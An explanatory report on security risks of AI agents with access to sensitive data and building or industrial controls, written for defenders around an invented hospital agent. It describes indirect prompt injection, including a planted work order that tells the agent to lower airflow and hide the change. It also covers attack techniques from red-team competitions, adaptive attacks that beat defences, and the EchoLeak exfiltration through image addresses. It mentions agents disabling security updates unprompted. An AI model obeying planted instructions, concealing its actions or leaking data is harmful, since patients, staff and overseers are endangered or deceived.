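# Security risks from AI agents with access to sensitive data and critical control systems

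## What AI agents are and which systems they are being connected to

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through tools and uses the results to choose the next ones. A language model on its own only produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent can search a mailbox, query a database, place an order or change the temperature in a room without waiting for a person to decide, and it may do several of these in a row before anyone checks. To be useful, it needs access to confidential information and working equipment, so anyone who influences the agent can also influence what happens to that information and equipment.

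The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses a similar definition. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which invites evidence from companies and researchers, defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding", the ordinary software that gives the model its tools. The request covers only agents that can cause lasting changes outside themselves, which excludes chatbots that only answer questions.

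### The agent loop

Consider an invented hospital. Its facilities department runs an agent that reads staff e-mail, contractors' work orders, room occupancy and the history of the building's sensors. The agent can order spare parts. It can also change ventilation and temperature setpoints, the target values that the building's controllers try to hold. On a Monday morning a nurse writes that a treatment room feels stuffy, and the following happens:

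1. The scaffolding assembles the context, meaning all the text the model will read on this pass: the hospital's standing instructions, a list of tools with a short description of each, the nurse's message and any relevant notes from earlier tasks.
2. The model reads the context and produces either a final answer or a request for a tool. Here it requests the room's airflow readings since Friday.
3. The scaffolding runs the request. The model itself has no connection to the sensors; ordinary code fetches the readings, using a login that the hospital issued to the agent.
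4. The scaffolding adds the readings to the context and the model reads the whole of it again. Airflow dropped on Saturday, so the model requests a search of the work orders.
5. The search returns a contractor's note about a clogged filter. Over the next few passes the model orders a new filter, raises the airflow setpoint until the filter arrives and writes back to the nurse. A pass without a tool request ends the loop.

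The model receives the contractor's note and the hospital's instructions as text in the same context. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research mainly from 2022 to 2025, lists the failure to keep instructions apart from content among the basic weaknesses of agents. Attackers exploit this weakness by planting instructions in material that an agent will read, a technique called indirect prompt injection.

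The model, not an engineer, composed this sequence of steps, and it might compose a different one tomorrow. The Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom warn in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* that identical prompts can lead to different actions, partly because a model's output has a random element. A hospital that tests a conventional control program against a list of inputs can expect the same results next month, but the same test tells it less about how an agent will behave.

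### The parts around the model

A system's attack surface consists of all the points where an unauthorized person can influence it or take data from it. Every part a developer attaches to the model makes the attack surface larger.

Each tool gives an AI agent access to some data or equipment, and whatever the tool returns goes into the agent's context. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that this output can include instructions to the model. Agents are also more likely to pick tools that have persuasive descriptions.

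Connectors let developers add tools to an agent without custom programming. The best known is the Model Context Protocol, a format that the AI company Anthropic published in 2024. It lets a program offer its tools to any agent that supports the format. If the hospital connects its parts supplier this way, the supplier's program also provides the tools' descriptions, so an outside company writes some of what the model reads. Attackers can publish a malicious tool under a name similar to a legitimate tool's, which is called squatting. Some agents load new software packages while they run, so they run code that nobody at the hospital has checked.

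Memory lets an agent carry notes from one task to another, so a false statement in an e-mail can affect more than the task in which the agent read it. The statement may reappear weeks later in a different task, where it looks like something the hospital itself recorded.

Some systems also create sub-agents, which each do part of a job and report back. An agent that accepts these reports without checking them adopts any errors or manipulation they contain. Xu and colleagues rate defences for the model itself as well established, but research on the risks of agents interacting with one another as largely exploratory.

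Finally, agents hold credentials, the passwords and digital keys they use to log in to other systems. An agent often has credentials for many services, as well as users' requests and internal documents, which makes it an attractive target for attackers.

Perhaps a dozen engineers at the hospital have a login that lets them change the airflow, but anyone can email a member of staff. If the same agent reads that email and sets the airflow, all of those people have an indirect route to the airflow controls.

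### Sensitive data and critical systems

Sensitive data is information that could harm a person or an organisation in the wrong hands, such as patient records, staff e-mail, contracts and passwords. Buildings and industrial plants also hold less obvious kinds. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners in six other countries, asks operators to protect network diagrams, equipment inventories and descriptions of operating sequences, because these stay useful to attackers for a long time. Even temperature and flow readings can reveal what an organisation is doing, and a burglar could learn from a hospital's occupancy history which rooms are empty at night.

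A critical system is one whose failure or misuse can injure people or stop a service they depend on. Some hold only data, such as a hospital's drug allergy records. Many others run equipment, and engineers call these operational technology (OT). NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), which NIST is revising, defines OT as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. The definition covers factory control, building automation and electronic door locks, and NIST says every critical infrastructure sector uses OT.

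NIST divides an OT system into the process, which produces the output, and the controller, which keeps the process to its specification. In a closed loop, the output feeds back to the controller. For example, a sensor measures the airflow in a treatment room, and the controller speeds up or slows down the fan until the reading matches the setpoint. An open loop runs on established settings without that feedback, and in manual mode people control the system.

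The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads its sensors, runs its program and commands the equipment in a repeating cycle. Supervisory control systems, often called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), sit above the PLCs. They collect readings, show them to operators and send the PLCs new setpoints. A building management system does similar work for heating, cooling, ventilation, lighting and sometimes doors. The hospital agent changes a setpoint in the building management system rather than moving a damper directly, and the controllers work towards that setpoint as they would any other.

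Engineers commonly group all this equipment into the levels of the Purdue Model. For each level, the table shows what it would contain in the hospital and the uses of AI that CISA lists, some established and some only potential.

| Level | What belongs there | In the hospital | AI uses listed by CISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, motors, valves | Airflow sensors, fans, dampers | Source of data for predictive models |
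| 1: local controllers | PLCs and similar devices | Controller of one ventilation unit | Small predictive models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help keep a safe state |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA, operators' screens | Screen for the ventilation plant | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Site-wide systems, databases of past readings | Central building management server, sensor history | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
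| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and corporate IT | E-mail, work orders, purchasing | Language models and agents for business processes; threat detection |

CISA places predictive models typically at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data that the operator has exported from the OT network. In that arrangement, data moves only upward. The hospital agent runs on the office network alongside e-mail and purchase orders, but it writes setpoints about two levels below, so a document on the office network can end up changing the air in a treatment room.

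### Why controllers accept commands without checking the sender

A controller usually cannot tell when a command comes from the wrong source. A command in Modbus, an old and widespread industrial protocol, names a device, a location in its memory and the value to write there. Nothing in the basic format proves who sent the command, and a controller acts on any well-formed command it receives. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), by CISA and four other US government bodies, states, "Most OT networks operate without authentication or encryption." Authentication verifies a sender's identity, and encryption makes a message unreadable to outsiders.

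OT security is weak partly for historical reasons. According to NIST, early OT systems were isolated and ran their own protocols on specialised hardware, so an intruder had to get into the building to attack them. Owners later connected them to office networks and allowed remote access, but kept the old equipment, which can last for decades. Newer equipment can be insecure too. CISA's *Secure by Demand* (2025), a guide for buyers, lists weak authentication and insecure default settings among the common faults of OT products.

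Secure versions of the protocols exist, including BACnet/SC for building automation and a form of Modbus that runs inside an encrypted connection. Such versions have been available for more than twenty years, according to a February 2026 CISA statement reproduced by MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology. Owners often switch the secure features off to simplify integration or keep older devices working. WaterISAC's notice to water utilities, *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026), describes how CISA interviewed operators to find out what holds them back. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* reports that operators mentioned cost and the fear of interrupting a service.

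That fear is reasonable because encryption can delay time-critical messages, and an expired security certificate could halt a plant that is meant to run day and night. For this reason, CISA generally prefers digital signatures, which prove the sender's identity and leave the message readable. Owners can also keep the old protocol and put a gateway in front of it to check and protect the traffic. This costs less than new equipment, but Help Net Security notes that traffic outside the gateway's coverage remains unprotected.

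A programmable logic controller (PLC) may be unable to distinguish a setpoint sent by a manipulated agent from the same setpoint sent by the chief engineer, so anyone connecting an agent has to check its commands before they reach the controller.

### Security and safety

CISA distinguishes security from safety. Security protects information and information systems against loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and much of it concerns deliberate misuse. Safety, in the engineering sense, protects people and property from physical harm. The theft of the hospital's list of contractors is a security failure but not a safety failure. If an engineer mistypes a setpoint and leaves a patient's room without enough fresh air, that is a safety failure with no attacker involved. If a stranger uses the agent to cause the same lack of fresh air, it is a failure of both security and safety.

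According to NIST, owners of operational technology (OT) typically put safety first, then integrity and availability ahead of confidentiality, whereas an office that handles patient records has good reason to put confidentiality first. These priorities can conflict, because an access control that keeps intruders out may also keep out an engineer during an emergency. CISA therefore treats emergency access to OT as non-negotiable.

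### Evidence on deployment in 2025 and 2026

Officials have described how organisations use AI in these settings much better than they have measured that use. The most useful distinction is between software that only advises and software that can change settings. In one advisory example from CISA, a machine learning program with read-only access to plant data recommends when to service equipment, and people decide whether to act. Most uses in CISA's table, such as fault warnings and maintenance forecasts, are also advisory. The clearest exceptions are at level 1, where some modern controllers run small pre-trained models as part of local control. These models are predictive and do not read e-mail. CISA also reports that manufacturers now build AI into OT devices, some of which may need an internet connection to work, and it expects more devices to have AI features for modifying control.

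The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that AI agents "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence sectors". These agencies are well placed to know, but they give no figures and name no operators. Their claim would cover both an agent that drafts purchase orders for a power company and one that opens circuit breakers. CISA's table places language models on business networks, which suggests that agents of the first kind are far more common, though the table doesn't count deployments. The Directorate and its partners also describe office agents that approve payments and sort customers' support requests, but these are scenarios written to illustrate a risk, not reports of real cases.

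*Office-in-the-Loop* describes a system, installed in a working office, in which a generative AI model predicted the best heating and cooling setpoints from sensor readings, occupants' comments on their comfort and past data. It reports energy savings of up to 47.92 per cent and comfort gains of up to 26.36 per cent. These are best-case figures, and the people who built the system also evaluated it, but most earlier work of this kind had been tested only in simulation. Such a model controls the heating and cooling if software applies its setpoints automatically, and only gives advice if an engineer enters them. The reported results do not distinguish between these arrangements, because the same setpoints would save the same energy in both.

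In a January 2026 request for information, NIST asked whether agents were widely deployed on the open internet and how their traffic might be tracked, and separately about agents that interact with machinery. The questions suggest that few good figures on deployment exist, even at NIST. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, found wide agreement among respondents that agents bring new threats and that security concerns hold back adoption. Respondents selected themselves, so their answers are informed opinion rather than a measure of how widely agents are used.

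The hospital agent reads mail and orders parts, which fits the office uses that officials describe. It also changes setpoints, which goes beyond what CISA regards as typical for a language model and beyond what official advice on AI in OT would allow without a person involved.

### Three sources of harm

An outsider can steer an AI agent by putting instructions in text it reads, such as an e-mail or a work order. The attacker doesn't need to steal a login or alter the software. If a hospital's agent acted on such instructions, the hospital's records would show its own agent making an authorised change.

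An outsider can also take over the agent's credentials or components. A thief who copies the agent's login to the building management system can use it without manipulating the model. Someone who tampers with a connected tool, or hides a backdoor in the model before the hospital buys it, gains similar control. NIST treats backdoored models as a risk specific to AI and sets aside flaws in login systems because all software shares them. That scope makes sense for a notice about new risks, but a hospital has to deal with both, since either can give an outsider the agent's powers.

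An agent can cause damage without an attacker. NIST lists among the risks of agents that models may take harmful actions "even in the absence of adversarial inputs". The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible, which might turn off security updates because they require restarts. If told to cut the energy bill, the hospital agent might reduce ventilation in every room that its occupancy data shows as empty, including one where the sensor has failed and a patient is asleep.

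## Instructions hidden in the material an agent reads

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read. The attack relies on untrusted content, which is any text, image or data that someone other than the agent's owner or an authorised user could have written. This includes most of the hospital agent's e-mail and work orders.

Suppose a stranger breaks into a contractor's e-mail account and sends the hospital a work order. Most of the order is accurate, including the report of a new filter and its part number. But the stranger has added a paragraph, written like a facilities procedure, with instructions to lower the airflow in an isolation room before closing the order and to leave this change out of any summary. A technician would probably find this odd and phone someone. When a nurse asks the hospital's AI agent whether the filter is in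 yet, the agent reads the whole order. If the model treats the added paragraph as part of its task, it outputs a request to the setpoint tool, and the scaffolding runs that request with the hospital's own login. The agent then tells the nurse only that the filter is new and the order is closed. An attacker could use a similar paragraph to request patient records.

### How it differs from related attacks

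Jailbreaking is an attack by the user, who tries to make a model produce what its developer has forbidden, such as advice on building a weapon. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) write that a jailbreak defeats the model designer's intentions, whereas a prompt injection defeats the user's. The nurse has done nothing wrong, and she is the person the work order deceives. If a user types an override straight to an agent, developers call it direct prompt injection and usually measure it separately.

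In data poisoning, an attacker slips altered examples into a model's training data, so the fault is already in the model when the hospital buys it. A malicious work order doesn't change the model, so deleting the order ends the attack unless the agent has copied the text into its memory. Xu and colleagues trace injection and jailbreaking to the same weakness, which they call "instruction boundary collapse", and poisoning to a different one.

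Security engineers often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack on databases that dates from the 1990s. Programs use the SQL language to query databases. If a program builds a query by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a web form, the visitor can type a piece of SQL and make the database run it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command.

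In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C argues that comparing the two leads developers to expect an equally complete fix for prompt injection. Databases treat commands and data differently, which gave programmers a boundary to enforce. In a language model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". For example, a job applicant could hide a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it for interview. Security researchers call a program a confused deputy when an outsider tricks it into using its legitimate authority on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C doubts that they can fully fix a language model, so he prefers to call it an "inherently confusable deputy".

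### Why models follow planted instructions

The model receives the hospital's instructions and the work order as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. It produces output by repeatedly calculating which token is likely to come next and adding one to the sequence. Developers train models to follow instructions in some parts of the sequence and treat other parts as material to work on, and the scaffolding can mark where a document begins and ends. But the model processes those marks as input to the same calculation, and nothing in the model prevents a sentence in the work order from affecting the output the way the hospital's instructions do.

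Attackers exploit this through imitation. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorted the attacks from a public competition into 27 strategies. The most successful was to plant text that resembled the model's own reasoning, as if the model had already considered and approved the harmful action. Imitating the markers that separate messages also worked well against OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

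An agent can't avoid the problem by ignoring documents, because it is supposed to act on some of what they say. When a contractor's work order reports a clogged filter, the hospital wants the agent to order a new one. The model has to decide which requests to act on, based on what the text means and who may ask for what.

### What the tests have measured

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an agent does what the attacker wanted. The rate depends heavily on who the attackers are, how often they can try and what the agent is doing, so figures from different tests are hard to compare.

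Early tests used prepared attacks. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a survey by Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), describes a test by Zhan and colleagues with 1,054 cases and 30 agents. An agent built on the model GPT-4 fell for roughly one attack in four. AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, became a common test bed. In it, an agent works through 97 everyday tasks while some of its tools return text containing planted instructions. Researchers can add their own attacks, but many ran only the ones supplied, and low attack success rates on those turned out to be weak evidence that an agent was secure.

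People were much better at finding weaknesses. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition that Gray Swan, a security company, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, held from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make 22 models break their rules in 44 simulated jobs. They succeeded more than 62,000 times in about 1.8 million attempts, or about 3.4 per cent, and every model failed repeatedly. Participants could address an agent directly or plant text in material it would read. Measured per session rather than per attempt, planted text succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time and direct attacks 5.7 per cent. When the goal was a forbidden action rather than forbidden words, the rates were 36.8 and 4.2 per cent.

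A later Gray Swan competition tested only indirect injection. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it. Dziemian and colleagues report attack success rates between 0.5 per cent, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and 8.5 per cent, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are lower than the 2025 figures, but the models, the counting and the conditions for success had all changed, so the drop doesn't measure progress.

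Unlike a stranger writing to a hospital, the participants saw the whole conversation before they wrote anything and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. However, they had only one turn to succeed. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. That seems too strong, because a few skilled participants had a disproportionate effect on the results, and a group made up entirely of such people might have done better.

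Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in only 0.5 per cent of about 12,000 attempts, but those successes were spread across 13 of 37 scenarios. They were also unusually effective against other models. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 44 of them on the other models, they worked between 44 and 81 per cent of the time. One template, which presents the situation as a simulation with its own control panel, succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes of wording.

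Developers publish their own measurements in system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 appeared on 24 July. According to TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, Anthropic developed the benchmark used in the card with Gray Swan and the British and American AI institutes. It contains 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios and replaced a benchmark from the 2025 competition that had become too easy for Claude models. The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes the results in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Opus 5, 16.5 per cent against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic helped to build the test and published the comparison, which is a reason for some caution about its lead.

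TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's August 2026 figures for Sol and its two less capable variants, Terra and Luna. Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks, which OpenAI generated with an automated attacker. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time against Sol, 3.32 per cent against Terra and 2.94 per cent against Luna. The order is reversed in Anthropic's card, where Luna is the most vulnerable, at 43.9 per cent within 15 attempts. The two companies used different attacks, and OpenAI may have changed the models between the tests. A buyer shouldn't choose between models based on a single table.

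According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), a secondary report with the newest OpenAI figure, GPT-6 Sol resists 97.13 per cent of indirect attacks, so nearly 3 per cent succeed. OpenAI describes its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, as "significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol". TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages for GPT-5.6 measure successful attempts in the company's test environments, not the probability of a real breach.

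How well a model resists these attacks can also depend on the job it is doing. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, Anthropic found that all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, without added safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time.

Older and smaller models are far more vulnerable to hidden instructions. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested five models on synthetic compliance documents with planted instructions. The attacks succeeded on average 10.7 per cent of the time against Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8 per cent against GPT-4o and between 83.8 and 89.7 per cent against three small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A hospital might choose such a model to keep patient data on its own machines, but this would make its agent much easier to hijack.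 The three models are not recent, and newer open ones may resist these attacks better.

### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

An attacker can usually send more than one e-mail. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a success rate of 1 per cent and 100 attempts, that chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

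Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the success rates of a set of strong attacks from Gray Swan against that model at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The table compares these and other published results with the formula's predictions from the rate for one attempt.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
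|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, benchmark in the Opus 5 card | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, benchmark in the Opus 5 card | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

Every measured figure is below the prediction, mainly because the formula applies one average to all scenarios. If attacks always succeeded in one scenario out of a hundred and never in the other 99, the success rate would be 1 per cent after one attempt and still 1 per cent after a hundred. Real tests fall between this case and one with fully independent attempts. The average matters less to the hospital than whether handling work orders is one of the weak scenarios, which the hospital can't learn from a system card.

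An attacker who sees why an attempt failed can write a better one, so the hundredth attempt may be more dangerous than the first. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, successes rose roughly in line with attempts until the end, which suggests that participants were not running out of ideas. But David C points out that failed tool calls can alert the owner while the attacker is still refining the method.

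### Defences in and around the model

The simplest defences change what the model reads. Spotlighting marks which text is trusted and which is not. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the document, so the request comes last in the context.

Other defences change the model. Developers can train it to follow an instruction hierarchy, which puts the owner's instructions above the user's, and both above anything a tool returns. They can also train it on known attacks, rewarding it for carrying on with the user's task. Without changing the model, developers can add a detection filter, a separate program, usually a small model, that examines incoming text and blocks whatever resembles an attack.

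Many of these methods looked excellent until October 2025, when Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, examined 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and others against injection. The developers had mostly tested them with fixed lists of attacks or general attack programs not tailored to the defence. Nasr and colleagues used attacks that adapted to the defence. In one method, a program writes several versions of the planted text, tries them on the defended system, scores the results and uses the best ones to write the next batch. They also trained attacker models by reinforcement learning and held a contest with more than 500 human participants.

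Most of the defences failed against the adaptive search. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching had kept the success rate of AgentDojo's supplied attacks as low as 1 per cent, but the adaptive search succeeded against them more than 95 per cent of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2 to 96 per cent. Attacks got past three of the four filters more than 90 per cent of the time, and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71 per cent of the time.

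Another defence, called MELON, runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request on the second run with a harmless request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the instruction must have come from the document. The automated search beat MELON 76 per cent of the time without using any information about its design. An attacker who knew the design succeeded 95 per cent of the time, using planted text that told the agent to act normally whenever its task was to summarise. The human participants collectively succeeded on every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search succeeded on 69 per cent.

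These numbers don't predict what happens when a stranger sends the hospital one e-mail, because the attackers had plenty of computing power and, against the filters, could see the filter's confidence score for each verdict. Nasr and colleagues tested whether anyone could break a defence and left open how many resources that would take. They still recommend filters as a way to stop unsophisticated attacks using few resources. Their results show that a score on a fixed list of attacks is not evidence of security.

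Developers have since begun to test against attackers that adapt. Anthropic tested its browser extension with a program that combines known techniques. Anthropic says the program gets 100 attempts in each environment. With Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 8.0 per cent of attacks succeeded. The original safeguards around the model reduced this only to 7.6 per cent, but improved ones reduced it to 1.4 per cent. This test is harder than a fixed list of attacks, although the program is less inventive than the people in the contests.

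Training has changed too. Nasr and colleagues noted that in image recognition, training gave meaningful protection only when it generated new attacks as the model learned. OpenAI built an attacker model, GPT-Red, used its injections to train GPT-5.6, and reports that GPT-5.6 became highly resistant to GPT-Red's attacks. It is less clear how well this resistance carries over to other attackers. On the benchmark in Anthropic's card, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0 per cent, hardly better than the 20.8 per cent of its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

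Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment that offers a possible reason. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two attack programs against the same small model. One collected 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then attacked both copies with three methods that had not been used in the training. In the worst case, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks and the other copy in 11. Forty tasks is a small sample, but the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups. The attack programs seem to find one trick and reword it thousands of times, so the model learns to resist little besides that trick.

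The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attack program for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check before each action whether that action serves the user's request. After this training, standard attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded less than 0.5 per cent of the time. Attackers who repeatedly rewrote their text over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10 per cent of 40 tasks, which the team had chosen because they were known to be vulnerable. The defences of 2025 did far worse, though the two studies used different tests.

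PIPETTE did not make the agent noticeably overcautious, as defences often do. In one comparison, the filter PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE, but it discarded so many of the documents the agent needed that the agent finished only 16.19 per cent of its users' tasks. In the hospital, a filter like that would protect the isolation room but prevent the agent from reading most work orders.

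### Whether developers can make a model immune

The argument that they cannot has four premises:

1. Current models receive instructions and outside text as one sequence, and nothing in the model enforces the difference.
2. A useful agent has to act on some of what it reads, so the model must judge which requests are legitimate.
3. A model learns this judgement from examples. There are unlimited ways to phrase a request, and no set of tests can cover them all.
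4. Attackers choose their wording, learn from failure and try again, so they will look for whatever errors remain.

If all four are true, the owner of an agent has to assume that some planted instruction will eventually work. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes Anthropic's success rate of about 1 per cent for browser attacks as a meaningful risk rather than a solved problem. Schneier thinks prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general, but says developers are getting much better at preventing it in specific cases.

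The best objection is that a defence needn't be perfect to be good enough. Hospitals already employ people, who also fall for fraudulent e-mails. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's browser test, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. VentureBeat reports that in an earlier test with 129 environments, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5 per cent of the time without safeguards and 0.5 per cent with them. There is also some evidence from outside the laboratories. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes a public challenge to extract a secret from an e-mail assistant running on Opus 4.6, in which nobody had succeeded after 6,000 attempts.

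Even when every attack in a test fails, later attacks may succeed. If the attempts were independent and typical of real attacks, 129 failed attacks out of 129 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 per cent, and 6,000 out of 6,000 with up to about 0.05 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Neither assumption holds against an attacker who adapts. Willison himself would not use such a system where an injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through. PromptArmor claims that its benchmark of business tasks, *FrontierBreach*, produced successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, though the company sells security services and has an interest in finding them.

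Some of the good results come from defences outside the model. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic as saying that the success rate of injection attacks drops to "~0" when Anthropic combines the model's training with injection detectors and a restricted mode of operation. This supports using layers of defence, as the NCSC recommends.

The four premises show that nobody can guarantee that today's models are immune to hidden instructions. They don't imply a minimum success rate for attacks, and a future design might keep instructions and data apart as current models do not. On the benchmark in Anthropic's card, the success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8 to 2.0 per cent for Opus 5. A rate that low may be acceptable if the agent only drafts replies for a nurse to read. For an agent that can change the air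 in an isolation room, David C advises assuming that an attacker could do anything the agent's tools allow, and limiting those tools with ordinary software outside the model. He suggests that this may not be a good use for a language model if the hospital can't tolerate the remaining risk.

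## How agents with access to private data leak it

An agent that follows a planted instruction can leak only the data it can read, and only through a channel that reaches the attacker. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gave the name "lethal trifecta" to three conditions that together let an outsider steal data:

1. The agent can read private data.
2. The agent reads untrusted content, so an attacker can put instructions in front of the model.
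3. The agent can send data to a place where the attacker can see it. Security engineers call this exfiltration.

The hospital agent meets all three conditions. It reads staff e-mail and room occupancy data, reads work orders from outside firms, and orders parts. An attacker who broke into a contractor's mailbox could send a work order telling the agent to list the pharmacy's night-time occupancy in the notes of its next order to that contractor.

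Removing any one condition blocks this theft. If the agent had no access to e-mail or occupancy data, the planted paragraph might still produce a strange order, but the order would contain nothing worth stealing. If the agent read only forms filled in by the hospital's own engineers, the stranger's paragraph would never reach the model. If the agent could only display plain text on a screen in the facilities office, the data would stay in the building. None of these measures depends on how well the model resists hidden instructions. Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95 per cent of attacks, because he considers that rate a failing grade in web security.

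Willison lists leaks in more than a dozen products since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and Google Bard. He says the companies promptly fixed almost all of them, mostly by removing the third condition, the channel through which data left. No company can do this for a customer who combines tools from several suppliers. Even a single connector can meet all three conditions. One for the programming site GitHub could read bug reports from strangers, read private code and publish changes.

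### Ways out that owners overlook

An agent can leak data through any tool that contacts an outside server, not just e-mail. For example, it can add private data to a web address after the server's name, and whoever runs the server can read the full address in its records. The table lists some channels the hospital might miss.

| Channel | How data could leave | Does someone at the hospital have to act? |
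|---|---|---|
| Link in an answer | The link's address contains the data | Yes, by clicking |
| Image in an answer | The browser requests an address that contains the data | No |
| Calendar entry | The invitation takes its title and notes to an outside guest | No |
| Order to a supplier | The supplier receives whatever the agent writes in the notes | No |
| Web search | The search terms contain the data | No |
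| Shared table or public ticket | The agent copies private data to a place the attacker can already read | No |

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, told Microsoft about an attack on it that they called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Only an organisation's employees could use Copilot, but anyone could send those employees an e-mail.

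The attack started with an e-mail to an employee that contained instructions for Copilot to take the most sensitive information in its context and put it in the address of an image. When the employee later asked Copilot about a work topic, its search could retrieve the e-mail along with internal documents. The researchers made this more likely by repeating the instructions under headings on many different office topics. To display Copilot's answer, the employee's browser requested the image, which sent the information to the attacker's server without the employee clicking on anything.

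Four protections failed, according to Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, the finders' own account:

- A filter looked for instructions aimed at an AI system. The e-mail never mentioned AI and seemed to address its human recipient.
- Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them.
- The browser could load images only from approved sites. One of these was a Microsoft Teams service that fetched other addresses on request, so it passed the data on.
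- Copilot normally names its sources. The e-mail told it not to, supposedly for compliance reasons.

Ravia says the team knows of no administrator setting or user precaution that could have prevented the attack. Copilot could send data out just by displaying an answer. But because it couldn't send e-mail on its own, as Reddy and Gujral (2025) note in *EchoLeak*, an administrator checking it against Willison's three conditions might have concluded that it had no way to send data out.

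Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers didn't need to install anything, and published the details on 11 June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw, and Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customer was affected. Outsiders have to rely on Microsoft's account, but no evidence of harm has appeared.

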